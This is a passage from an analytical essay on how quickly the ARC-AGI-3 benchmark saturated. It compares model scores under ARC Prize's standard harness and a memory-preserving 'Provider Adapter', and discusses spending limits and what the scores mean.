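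There is little sign that counting moves in version 3 slowed saturation. Version 1 lasted about five years before o3 reached 87.5%, and version 2 lasted 11 months before Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Version 3 scores reached 99.9% just over five months after launch. Models were also improving faster by then, so it is unclear how long version 3 would have lasted if it had scored only completed levels. Counting moves did stop systems from scoring well by trying moves at random, and it probably made the rise look more sudden by keeping early scores near zero.

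### One model with two scores

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
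| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what information from earlier moves stays available to the model. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry from one move to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions instead of cutting off the oldest part.

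OpenAI had complained in July about the older harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. With its reasoning retained and its history condensed, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

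Astra's costs also show that the adapter's benefit did not come only from letting it spend more. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090, and the maximum setting gave a much better score for about half the money, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% for $23,457 even with reasoning turned off.

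### Which score counts

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives models from different companies a shared interface, so people can compare them. It also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Its early tests gave it good reason to distrust harnesses built for the benchmark, because one had supplied a strategy that suited some games rather than a general ability to learn new ones. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

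By July 2026, several such harnesses had reached 99% or more on the public games, at a cost of $400 to $3,000. But these scores were self-reported, and the harnesses' makers could study the games beforehand. A harness with a stored record of human play can score 100% on the public set without understanding the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used a stronger model or setting to rerun games that had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

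The adapter is different because it contains no information about the games. OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general settings if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. He adds that testers must report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

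Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, fairly objects that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in about two months.

But Constantin's headline is too strong. With similar memory settings, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra's 99.9% on the harder, private games required a better model as well as a better harness.

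The adapter score is better evidence of whether AI can solve these games. The adapter gives the model no answers, and its run cost less than the standard one. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, though those conditions can suit one company's models better than another's.

The choice also determines whether version 3 is saturated. ARC Prize's latest list has GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. These appear to be adapter scores, and they barely separate the leaders. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Argon by 31. Restricting the models' memory has kept the test useful for ranking them, much as the spending limit did for version 2.

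### Tightening the limit again

A stricter spending limit would have kept version 3 unsaturated for longer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% and exceeded ARC Prize's former testing limit of $10,000 per model. Every Astra run cost more than $10,000. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at $10,000, and each game in a run had cost the same, the run that scored 99.9% would have covered about half the games and scored about 53%. The run that scored 62.7% would have scored about 24%.

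Even that might not have helped for long, because small systems are improving quickly on version 3 too. In June, the leading contest entry ran an open model with 27 billion parameters on the contest's own hardware (ARC Prize, 2026). Its makers, Tufa Labs, won the final contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the contest uses different games and lets teams design their systems for those games. The $700,000 grand prize for version 3 remains unclaimed.

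Evaluators can always lower the spending limit. Case and Danger's program uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each, less than a five-thousandth of what the 2025 winner spent per puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model, trained from scratch, that solves 44% of version 1's public puzzles. Vakde considers that benchmark unsaturated for systems that learn from little data, even though commercial models have almost solved it.

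But a very small budget changes what the benchmark measures. At 42 cents per puzzle, contestants could still use language models of a useful size. At a few thousandths of a cent, the contest would mostly compare hand-designed programs, and the results would be weak evidence about the best AI systems. ARC Prize has chosen to replace the tasks instead. The 2026 contest was the last to use version 2, and version 4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.
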